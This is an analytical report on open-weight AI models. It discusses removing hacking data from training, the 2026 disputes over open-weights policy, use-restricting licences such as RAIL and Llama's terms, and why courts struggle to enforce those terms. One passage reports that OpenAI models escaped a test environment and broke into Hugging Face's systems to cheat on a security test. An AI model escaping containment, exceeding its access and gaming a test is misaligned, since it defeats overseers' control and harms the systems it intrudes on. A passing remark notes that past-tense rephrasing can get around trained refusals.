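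It worked better as a way to limit marginal risk. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash, a model that attackers could already download. The released version scored slightly lower, so on this test Moonshot met its stated aim of not extending what open models could do. The company also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that powerful abilities should spread gradually so that defenders can benefit from them. This principle is weak because a competitor can raise the limit. Once DeepSeek had published a model that solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks, Moonshot could publish one that solved 81 per cent and still say that it had added nothing.

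Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for the virus data that Evo 2's developers left out, because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Both require a model to read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and test its guesses. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer could remove more of that ability by teaching the model less about programming, but few people would then want to use the model.

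Someone could also train the released weights on the missing security material, much of which is public. This would be expensive for a model with about 3 trillion weights, and it could be expected to restore at most the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed.

Moonshot's percentages apply only to its own tasks. Kimi K3 solved a third of those tasks but achieved full control in none of the 41 browser tasks in the government tests. K3.1 Pro's score of 81 per cent therefore does not mean that it could break into four out of five well-protected programs.

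A duty to publish every model trained on public data, or every checkpoint, could have made the precaution useless. To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot had to train the version that solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the duty would have covered that version too.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The US and Chinese governments both considered restricting open models in the summer of 2026. On 12 July Lambert, who writes about open models, reported White House talks about an executive order that would probably apply only to Chinese models and to government use. Lambert expected officials to ban or indefinitely delay any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2 within six months.

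Later that month, according to Uren, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Moonshot could face sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally need a licence to supply. The White House also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. These accusations concern trade and intellectual property, and a model trained with permission on lawfully bought chips would be just as dangerous in the hands of a hacker.

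Uren noted reports that the Chinese government might restrict exports of AI technology, including open-weight models. Chinese companies had published their weights partly to win users abroad, and the government had presented AI as a global public good. Uren doubted that the government would stay comfortable with strong models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

Supporters of open models replied on 24 July with an open letter. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a longer list that adds OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find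 faults in a model they can inspect, and that having only a few closed models would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, is on neither list. In announcing Project Glasswing, it said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and that it expected hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview to spread before long to people who might not use them safely. Lambert says that the company leads a political campaign against Chinese models, and that by complaining about distillation it is effectively asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States. This is a critic's interpretation of Anthropic's proposals. Lambert also points out that Anthropic would gain commercially from such a ban. That is a reason to examine its evidence carefully, but it does not reduce the danger.

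An American ban would do little about weights already in circulation. Law-abiding companies would stop using them, but criminals could still download them from servers abroad. Lambert argues that only a global agreement could limit what open models can do, and that no such agreement is close. This is a strong argument against banning an existing model but a weaker one against controls on future models, because a government can stop a developer in its territory before it releases the weights. Chinese export controls would therefore probably do more to prevent the spread of Chinese models than an American ban on using them.

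Hugging Face provided the best example of what defenders could lose. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the company's systems to cheat on a security test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it included real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without any sensitive data leaving the company.

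The example supports publishing models like GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the closed models. It gives less support to publishing the strongest hacking model available, because Hugging Face could have used a closed model if the provider had verified the company's identity and relaxed the safeguards. Anthropic's levels of access for security professionals are meant to allow this, but they let Anthropic decide who counts as a defender, and all eleven of its launch partners were based in the United States. An independent body could make those decisions instead, and Anthropic has suggested that one might eventually take over this kind of security work.

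Eight of those eleven launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, also appear on the longer list of signatories. They evidently saw no contradiction between supporting open weights and using a model that Anthropic refused to publish. The letter's signatories ask governments to avoid premature restrictions and to give researchers more computing power, but they do not ask governments to make any developer open a model.

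## BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and licences that restrict use

Moonshot tried to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from its training data. An easier approach is to publish a model without removing any of its capabilities, under a licence that forbids harmful uses, as developers do with Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). If these licences stopped attackers, a legislature could require developers to publish their weights and rely on the licence to prevent harm.

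### How the licences arose

According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the initiative began in 2019 and first wrote licences for source code and finished programs. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued that a licence could turn voluntary ethical guidelines into legally enforceable rules. Each developer would decide which uses of their system to forbid. They proposed these licences to supplement legislation, not replace it.

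Until then, a research group worried about misuse usually had to choose between a permissive licence such as MIT and keeping the model private. BigScience, the international research project behind the language model BLOOM, wanted another option. BLOOM's licence, dated 19 May 2022, lists 13 forbidden uses (BigScience, 2022). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that these came from BLOOM's own documentation, the participants' opinions, scientific evidence and proposed laws such as the EU's AI Act.

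Stability AI released its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August 2022 under a licence based on BLOOM's. According to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), it ran on most newer consumer hardware, so people could use it in private on their own computers.

### Stable Diffusion's licence, clause by clause

The licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), lets anyone copy, modify and share the model, for free and anywhere in the world, and the copyright permission is irrevocable. It also grants a patent licence, which ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the model. Both permissions are subject to conditions set out later in the licence.

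Two definitions make those conditions broad. "Derivatives" include fine-tuned versions and new models trained on Stable Diffusion's output to imitate it. "Distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service, which the ordinary GPL does not count as distribution.

An attachment lists 11 forbidden uses. Users may not break any applicable law, exploit minors, harass or defame people, spread false information to harm others, or spread personal information that could be used to harm someone. They may not discriminate against people because of their social behaviour, personality or legally protected characteristics, or manipulate a vulnerable group in a harmful way. The list also rules out medical advice, fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and information for use in law enforcement or immigration cases, such as predictions that a person will commit a crime.

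BLOOM's list bans the same 11 uses, as well as impersonation and publishing text without saying that a machine wrote it. *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* invited comments, and one reader expressed "a serious concern" about the labelling rule. Neither list mentions malware or weapons, so only general rules, such as the ban on unlawful use, cover hacking.

The flow-down clause applies to anyone who passes the model on, whether or not they have changed it. They must include the restrictions in their agreement with each recipient as "an enforceable provision", give notice of them and supply a copy of the licence. They can choose the other terms themselves. A company can therefore fine-tune Stable Diffusion, keep the new weights secret and charge for access, provided its customers accept the 11 prohibitions.

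Like copyleft licences such as the GPL, Stable Diffusion's licence attaches a condition that follows the work from one recipient to the next. The GPL's condition preserves each recipient's freedom to use, study and change a program, while Stable Diffusion's preserves a list of prohibitions.

| | GPL | Stable Diffusion's licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each recipient must pass on | The same freedoms, with the source code | The same forbidden uses |
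| Can a company distribute a closed version? | No | Yes |
| Does a hosted service trigger the condition? | No, except under the Affero version | Yes |
| Forbidden uses | None | 11 |

The wording leaves it unclear who would enforce the prohibitions. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Mitchell, a lawyer, imagines that BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company had to do anything. The clause requires people to make the restrictions enforceable, but it does not require them to enforce the restrictions.

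The licensor also reserves the right to restrict unlawful or forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", to update the model and to change its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These powers suit a hosted service, but Stable Diffusion's weights are files on the user's disk. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0, after filtering adult images out of the training data. Many users disliked the new version and kept using an older one.

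### The variants and StarCoder

The letters at the end of a RAIL licence's name show which parts of an AI system the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. A RAIL-MS licence, for example, restricts the model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients share modified versions on terms of their choice, as long as the restrictions remain. Licences without the prefix can be much stricter, and some allow only research.

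The RAIL Initiative adopted the prefix because BLOOM's licence had confused people. Its *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* reports that many had asked whether they could redistribute BLOOM, which the licence allowed.

How much a licence can prevent depends on which parts of a system it covers. BLOOM's restrictions cover the weights but not the related source code, which is under Apache 2.0. A group with enough money could therefore use the code to train a similar model without accepting any of the 13 prohibitions.

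The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes program code, revised the earlier design. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow organised BigCode, the project behind the model, and OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates the licence to May 2023. BigCode again restricted the weights and put the code under Apache 2.0. It added a ban on generating or spreading malware, since a coding model could plausibly help people do so, and dropped the duty to use the latest version. It also acknowledged that the model has no built-in way to restrict use remotely, although a company that hosts the model can cancel a customer's access.

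BigCode also made the flow-down clause easier for businesses to comply with. A company that builds a coding assistant on StarCoder can reword the restrictions to match its existing contracts, provided the new wording achieves the same purpose. It must also document its version at least as well as BigCode documented the original.

Developers can now assemble a licence from standard parts. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 licences that people created with an online generator between March 2024 and May 2025. Every licence includes ten mandatory restrictions, one of which forbids use for weaponry or warfare, and users can add 15 more. Only 19 per cent of the licences included the optional ban on malware. The most popular optional clause, against intentionally misleading people, appeared in 25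 per cent. Most people who used the generator were evidently not thinking about hacking, although many of their models may have had little ability to help with it.

### Growth and relative decline

Restricted licences spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted them among the models on Hugging Face that had any licence. The 2025 paper by McDuff and colleagues repeated the exercise with almost 650,000 licensed models:

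| Date | Models under RAIL licences | Share of licensed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 78,000 | 12.1% |

The number of models under these licences nearly doubled after January 2024, which the 2025 paper describes as increasing adoption, but their share halved. In 2025, 61.5 per cent of licensed models had ordinary open-source licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 or the GPL. The decline in share was probably slightly larger than the table suggests, because the 2025 paper uses "RAIL" for any licence that restricts use, while the earlier study counted 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 licence separately. Including them would raise the share for January 2024 to 26 per cent.

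These figures are a poor measure of how many developers chose to restrict their models. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result has to keep the restrictions, and image generators were the most common type of model under these licences. Much of the early growth may therefore reflect Stable Diffusion's popularity. The count also gives a student's experiment the same weight as a leading company's main model. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads in January 2024, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

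Among prominent models, the 2025 paper lists Llama, Google's Gemma, Falcon and Tencent's Hunyuan-large as having use restrictions, and Mistral, Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi as having none. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released its next major model, R1, and later V4-Pro under the MIT licence. Stability AI moved its image models from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues think developers are unsure about restrictions that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

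Since then, the largest open models seem to have moved towards permissive licences. Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models, and most of their large models carry fairly relaxed licences, according to TMTPost. BLOOM's licence would also count as relaxed even though it restricts use, so the share of models with no use restrictions could be lower. But DeepSeek, a leading developer, dropped its restrictions just as its models were becoming more capable.

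### Are restricted licences open?

The Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to exclude any person, group or field of activity. BigCode accepts that its own licence does not meet this requirement. The rule means that a hospital can build a system from 20 open-source programs without checking whether each licence allows medical use. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give "medical advice", so a hospital that added BLOOM would have to ask its lawyers whether its system does this.

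Some people on the Open Source Initiative's forum thought that this test gave too much weight to use. In the thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one contributor argued that BLOOM's licence mainly affects the freedom to run the model for any purpose. BigScience had shared its code and data-collection methods, so others could study the model and, with enough computing power, train their own. A company that publishes only weights under the MIT licence gives researchers much less to examine. BLOOM is therefore more open to people who want to understand a model, although its licence raises legal doubts for those who want to build a product.

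The Free Software Foundation goes further and considers the restrictions unethical. In an April 2026 statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses … are Unethical and Nonfree*, it objects that RAIL licences do not require developers to supply the training data, settings, weights or source code users need to control their own computing. It adds that denying people a program also stops them from using it for the common good. The complaint about missing material is fair, but it applies equally to the MIT licence. The foundation's remedy is strong copyleft, with copyrights held by organisations that can afford to enforce it. That would keep models open but do nothing to prevent their misuse.

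The foundation also objects that Meta's terms give a licensor powers that only elected governments should exercise, according to Slashdot's *FSF: Meta's License for Its Llama 3.1 AI Model*. BigCode replies that the people who build a model should do what they can to prevent harm from it. McDuff and colleagues add that legislation is slow and cannot account for the weaknesses of each model. A translation system that makes many mistakes may be fine for reading a menu but dangerous for a medical document, and its developers are likely to know this before legislators do.

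This reply works well for rules based on a model's technical limits, such as the ban on medical advice. It is less convincing for rules about defamation or discrimination, where the developer has no special knowledge and most countries already have laws. The ban on breaking "any applicable" law adds a private penalty to laws that the developer might find repugnant. A journalist who uses BLOOM to write about corruption in a country that forbids criticism of the government breaches the licence as well as the law.

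Vague wording is a further problem. BLOOM's licence forbids generating information for use in "immigration or asylum processes". Its drafters probably meant software that predicts which applicants will commit fraud, since they give that kind of prediction as an example. But a charity that used this multilingual model to translate a refugee's statement might also breach the licence. BigCode admits that it is hard to draft rules that are neither too general nor too narrow, and invites questions. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, Mitchell (2023) responds to doubts raised by another lawyer, Kate Downing, and challenges the idea that vagueness alone deprives a licence rule of legal effect. Even if Mitchell is right, a cautious charity would probably use another model.

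Restrictions also make it harder to combine projects. The GPL forbids additional restrictions, so a developer who builds on GPL software may be unable to use an OpenRAIL licence. If a system contains parts under two different RAIL licences, its developer will probably have to follow the stricter rules of each. Because of the flow-down clause, the Freedom of Development Project had to write a special version of its licence for people who modify Stable Diffusion, the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, which includes a list of prohibited uses. The project warns that this version is no longer a free software licence and recommends it only for such models.

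Ai2 first released Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo models, under a licence that restricted use. It then switched Dolma to a permissive licence, which enabled it to release OLMo under Apache 2.0.

McDuff and colleagues propose that licence authors agree on a standard core of restrictions and add others only for particular fields such as medicine. This would reduce the confusion and some of the incompatibility between RAIL licences, but the Open Source Initiative and the Free Software Foundation would still object, because they oppose any restriction on use.

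### Whom a prohibition deters

Mitchell thinks that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least against people who read the terms and could be identified and held to account. Its effect depends heavily on the user. Suppose a company could earn $1 million by using a model to score job applicants in a way the licence forbids. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 million in damages and customers, its expected loss is $2 million, so it should not use the model this way. An anonymous user with $5,000 in savings and a one in a thousand chance of being identified has an expected loss of only $5.

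Lawyers at large companies also read licences before engineers use a model, and they may reject the model even when a lawsuit is unlikely. The dispute over Llama's licence illustrates the separate question of whether a court would enforce the terms.

Misuse of image generators shows that banning a use in a licence does not always prevent it. Stability AI (2023) told the US House of Representatives that Stable Diffusion was subject to an "ethical use license", which forbids exploiting minors. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then make images offline,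 where nobody could detect them doing so.

In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man who, they alleged, had used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The charges came under criminal law, and investigators found him through a report from Instagram, which could see what he was doing on its service. Someone willing to risk years in prison will not be deterred by the possibility that a software developer might sue.

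We can't tell from these cases how many people the licence deterred, because a company that quietly drops a plan leaves no record. But the cases do show that a prohibition adds least against the most harmful misuse, which is usually a crime already and is committed by people who hide their identity. A licence adds more when a use is legal, the developer objects to it and the user operates openly. For example, local law might allow a software company to sell crime predictions to the police, but the licence would forbid it from using BLOOM to make them.

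Even then, the developer has to discover the breach. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Software can search public code for a restricted model, but it can't show what someone uses the model for. Developers could put hidden marks in a model or its output to help trace misuse, and the public could report misuse they see. A university group would still struggle to investigate the reports and pay for a lawsuit.

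Licence restrictions could be somewhat easier to enforce on larger models. Stable Diffusion runs on a home computer, but most people can use a model as large as DeepSeek V4-Pro only through a hosting company. Under an OpenRAIL licence, that company would have to include the restrictions in its own terms, and it could close the accounts of customers who broke them. This would stop some casual misuse, but a determined criminal could still rent processors and run the weights without telling anyone why.

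Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could require companies to enforce the restrictions against their own users and report suspected breaches, and could let victims of misuse sue. A woman whose former colleague has made fake sexual images of her has a much stronger reason to act than a distant research group. These changes would help when the victim can identify the person responsible.

The licences may also affect how many models become public. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers for the 2024 paper, all of whom had released their work under such licences. A common theme was the tension between wanting to share the work and worrying about how others would use it. Mitchell wonders whether part of the licence's purpose is to let developers feel moral enough to publish. That is a benefit when a model has little capacity for harm, because the developer might otherwise have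 kept useful research private. But if a model had strong hacking abilities, a licence that reassured its developer without restraining attackers would increase proliferation risk.

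## Llama and the enforcement of model licences

The lists of forbidden uses in BLOOM's and Stable Diffusion's licences have legal force only if a court upholds them. Llama, the family of language models that Meta began to publish in 2023, is a good test because Meta can afford to sue, and researchers linked to China's military have published papers describing how they used Llama for purposes that Meta forbids.

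### What the Llama licence requires

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, modify and share the model free of charge. However, a company needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse, if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 2, released on 18 July 2023, that month was June. A company that passes 700 million users later can keep using the version it already has. Fortune (2023) described the clause as a move to lock out rivals.

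Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product that contains it, must display the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama or its answers to train another model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama". Llama 2's terms were stricter and did not let people use the model or its answers to improve any other large language model (Meta, 2023). Henderson and Lemley (2025) note in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that Meta replaced this ban with the naming duty in Llama 3.1.

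The licence also requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, which for Llama 2 banned uses including military applications, weapons development and inciting violence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids people to present the model's answers as human work or to hide its known dangers from their users. It also withholds Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps the threshold of 700 million users.

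If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California. Anyone who passes Llama on must include a copy of the agreement but, unlike under a RAIL licence, does not have to write the forbidden uses into an enforceable contract with the recipient.

### ChatBIT and the ban on military use

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article, describes a June 2024 paper about a chatbot called ChatBIT. The paper's six researchers came from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight version of Llama to gather intelligence and answer military questions, and they hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions. Another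 paper, by two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming electronics from the air.

It is hard to tell how much Llama helped. In *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) judged that ChatBIT appeared to beat comparable models in demonstrations. But its developers did not explain how they had measured performance, and Reuters could not establish what the system could do. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in most models' training data. That comparison proves little, because fine-tuning normally takes far less data than training from scratch.

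Meta told Reuters that any use of Llama by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it did not go to court. According to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*, Meta also called the model "outdated" and said its role was minor compared with China's own spending on AI.

Meta had few useful options. It could have ended the researchers' licence and told them to delete the model, but it had no way to check that they did. A judge in California could have ordered them to stop, but the Academy would probably have claimed immunity as part of a foreign state, or ignored the order. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that enforcing the military ban "remains a challenge".

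Meta might not even have been able to prove that the researchers had agreed to the ban. Reuters names the base model as Llama 2, but The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B, the name of an earlier model. Meta gave that earlier model only to approved researchers, but copies soon leaked. Anyone could have downloaded a leaked copy without accepting any terms from Meta.

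In the same month as the Reuters report, Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US national security agencies and their contractors. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* reports similar access for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's ban on military use now applied to some countries' militaries but not others. A company that writes a restriction can waive it for customers it favours, which is one reason not to treat a licence as a substitute for a law.

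Meta has since released a model without the ban, so an army that fine-tuned it would not be breaking its licence. The model, Muse Glimmer, has 30 billion weights and was released on 10 August 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change from "the janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison, *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Amanda Brock, the head of the industry body OpenUK, points out that Meta still withheld the training data and code (quoted in Saini, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, 2026). Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, as part of an effort to compete with Chinese developers (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

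### Copyright in the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined how a model's maker might enforce such terms in the United States. Each route requires the maker to prove something different:

| Route | What the model's maker must prove | Does it reach someone who got the weights from a third party? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | The maker owns a copyright in the weights, and the user copied them without permission | Yes, if the copyright exists |
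| Contract | The user agreed to the terms and broke them | Usually not |
| Ban on bypassing digital locks (DMCA) | The user got past a lock that protects a copyrighted work | In principle, but open weights have no lock |
| Computer-misuse law | The user entered a computer, or part of one, without permission | No, because the weights are on the user's own machine |
| Torts, such as trespass or unfair competition | The user damaged the maker's computers or profited wrongly from its work | Rarely |

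Copyright would be by far the most useful basis for enforcing a model licence, since it binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the model's maker. But Henderson and Lemley think that weights probably have no copyright. American law protects only works with a human author, and the U.S. Copyright Office requires a person to have had creative control over the work. It compares someone who types a request into an image generator to a customer who describes a picture to an artist and lets the artist decide how to paint it. Similarly, a model's developers choose the data and the training method, but the training program sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody chose.

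Weights also function as a procedure for turning an input into an output, and US copyright law does not protect procedures or methods of operation, however they are written down.

Meta could reply that courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, since the 1980s, although hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is translated from a program a person wrote, while no human-written text corresponds to a model's weights in the same way. Their distinction seems right for most of a large model, but no court has tested it. Lawyers have made similar arguments about Canadian and EU law.

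A developer might instead claim copyright in the training dataset or in the software that runs the model. The dataset could count as a protected compilation if someone selected its contents creatively, but taking everything available on the internet is not creative selection. In any case, a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as a derivative work. The software probably is protected by copyright, but users can run the weights with one of several other programs.

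Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a company could write a text of its own, train its model to memorise it, and then claim that anyone who copies the weights also copies the text. The argument would be risky for a company that authors are suing, because those authors also say that models contain copies of their works.

### Conditions and promises

Supporters of model licences can point to cases in which courts enforced open-source licences. The leading American case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model trains. A competing company copied some of the program's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, which the licence required it to keep. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed, partly because the licence allowed copying "provided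 that" the user kept to its terms, so anyone who copied without keeping to them infringed copyright.

The ruling depends on a distinction between a condition, which limits the permission, and a promise (lawyers say "covenant"), which the user makes alongside it. Suppose a programmer publishes a chess program. Users may distribute copies only if her name stays on them, and they must not use the program to cheat in tournaments. A shop that sells copies without her name infringes her copyright, because distribution needs her permission and she gave it only on that condition. She can ask for an injunction, even if the shop never spoke to her. A player who cheats with a lawful copy has broken a promise at most. She would have to prove that the player agreed to it and that the cheating caused her a loss.

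Drafters cannot turn every rule in a licence into a condition by putting "provided that" in front of it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a ban on bots in the online game *World of Warcraft*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term is connected to a right that copyright gives, such as the right to copy or distribute. Playing with a bot involved no such right, so a player who did so broke a promise but did not infringe copyright.

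On this reasoning, the Llama licence's requirement to keep a copyright notice on distributed copies looks like a condition, while its ban on espionage looks more like a promise. Meta would have a somewhat better argument about ChatBIT, whose developers altered the weights as well as using them, because the right to adapt a work belongs to the copyright owner.

All this assumes that copyright covers the weights. It covered Jacobsen's program, because people had written it, and the GPL library in the French case against Orange. If it doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, so a licence has no permission to attach conditions to, and even Llama's notice requirement would be only a contractual promise.

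### Contracts and copies from third parties

The obvious alternative is to enforce the licence as a contract, which does not require a copyright. The maker must first show that the user agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit enforces terms that people accept by clicking a button, but not terms that are merely posted on a website. Terms mentioned near the button on a sign-in page fall somewhere in between. People who download Llama from Meta's official repository have to click to accept the licence, so Meta can probably prove that they agreed.

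Many people get open models from sources other than the developer. A researcher might accept Meta's terms, fine-tune Llama, and upload the new version to a file-sharing site without the licence. A company that downloads it would not have seen or agreed to the terms. Meta's licence states that anyone who uses or distributes any part of the model agrees to be bound by it, but the company would never have received that licence. Meta could sue the researcher for leaving it out, but that would be little help if the researcher has no money and the company has already built a surveillance system with the model.

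Courts have sometimes accepted licence terms that bind later owners of software, mainly when the terms appear on screen for each new user. Model weights are files of numbers, so they cannot show the terms to new users.

Even a user who clicked to accept the Llama licence may face little penalty for breaking it. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and Meta's loss is hard to identify when someone misuses a model it gives away. A judge could order the user to stop if Meta could find them.

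Courts may also refuse to enforce a licence term because it harms competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeal court would not let a software company enforce its copyright because its licence barred customers from developing competing products for 99 years. Llama 2's ban on improving rival models is open to a similar objection. However, the doctrine in that case applies to copyright claims, so a court would have to rely on antitrust law or public policy to refuse to enforce the ban itself.

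### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides state rights equivalent to its own under a doctrine called pre-emption. Pre-emption can defeat a claim even when the material has no copyright. Congress chose to leave facts and ideas free for everyone, and a company could undo that choice if its website terms could forbid copying them.

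Most courts ask whether the claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement, but they disagree about whether a contract always provides one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple agreement between two parties does, and it enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings. The Second Circuit is stricter. In 2022 it rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court found that Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law already governs.

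Judge William Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's training, went further in 2024. The social network X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. X's users had given it only a non-exclusive licence to their posts. Alsup found that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system" through terms that hundreds of millions of people had to accept. Those terms would have let X exclude others from material it did not own, removed the defence of fair use, and restricted information that Congress had left free. He held that copyright law overrode X's claims because they conflicted with that law's purposes.

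If a model's maker has no copyright in its weights, it is in much the same position as X. Terms that restrict copying or competition are the most likely to fail, so Llama 2's ban on using its output to train other models was especially weak. Henderson and Lemley think a court is more likely to enforce a ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code, because it restricts what the model is used for and protects interests outside copyright. Alsup made a comparable exception for privacy laws. But even a ban on harmful uses could fail if other judges adopt his approach.

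The result may depend on where the case is heard, and Meta has chosen California. Federal courts there follow the Ninth Circuit, which Henderson and Lemley list as only "perhaps" rejecting the *ProCD* rule.

### Digital locks, hacking and torts

The DMCA protects copyright notices and also forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Someone who downloads open weights does not have to bypass any such measure. A developer could argue that a model's trained refusals are one, but users sometimes get past them by accident, for example by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that evading these safeguards, or fine-tuning a model in a way that avoids them, is not circumvention under the DMCA.

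The DMCA also lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing files, and Meta sent such requests in March 2023 when copies of the first Llama leaked. It eventually gave up because the copies kept spreading and some people who had posted them contested the requests.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without permission or exceed the access they have. Some courts used to apply it to anyone who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a person who may use a system does not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A user who runs Llama on their own computer does not enter Meta's computers, so breaching the licence does not violate the Act. If they use Llama to break into a hospital's network, the break-in itself violates the Act.

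Trespass requires damage to property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of critical emails to its staff, because the emails had not harmed its computers. Running downloaded weights does not affect the developer's computers either. Copyright law generally pre-empts claims for unfair competition or unjust enrichment if the wrong consists of copying. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner keeps secret, so it does not cover published weights.

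### Why model makers had not sued

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that they knew of no model maker that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of such terms. Makers had had opportunities to do so, since people had openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The cost of suing is a poor explanation for their inaction, because some of the makers are among the world's largest companies.

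A better explanation for model makers' reluctance to sue is that even winning could hurt them. AI companies collect much of their training data from websites, and many of these now forbid it in their terms. If Meta persuaded a court that posted terms bind anyone who copies a public file, newspapers could use the ruling against Meta. If Meta lost, the judgment would weaken every other licence of the same kind. Companies with a commercial reason to sue may take these risks first, so the earliest lawsuits are more likely to concern rival models than harassment or weapons.

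Closing a user's account is easier than suing, but it works only for hosted models. In January 2024 OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president.

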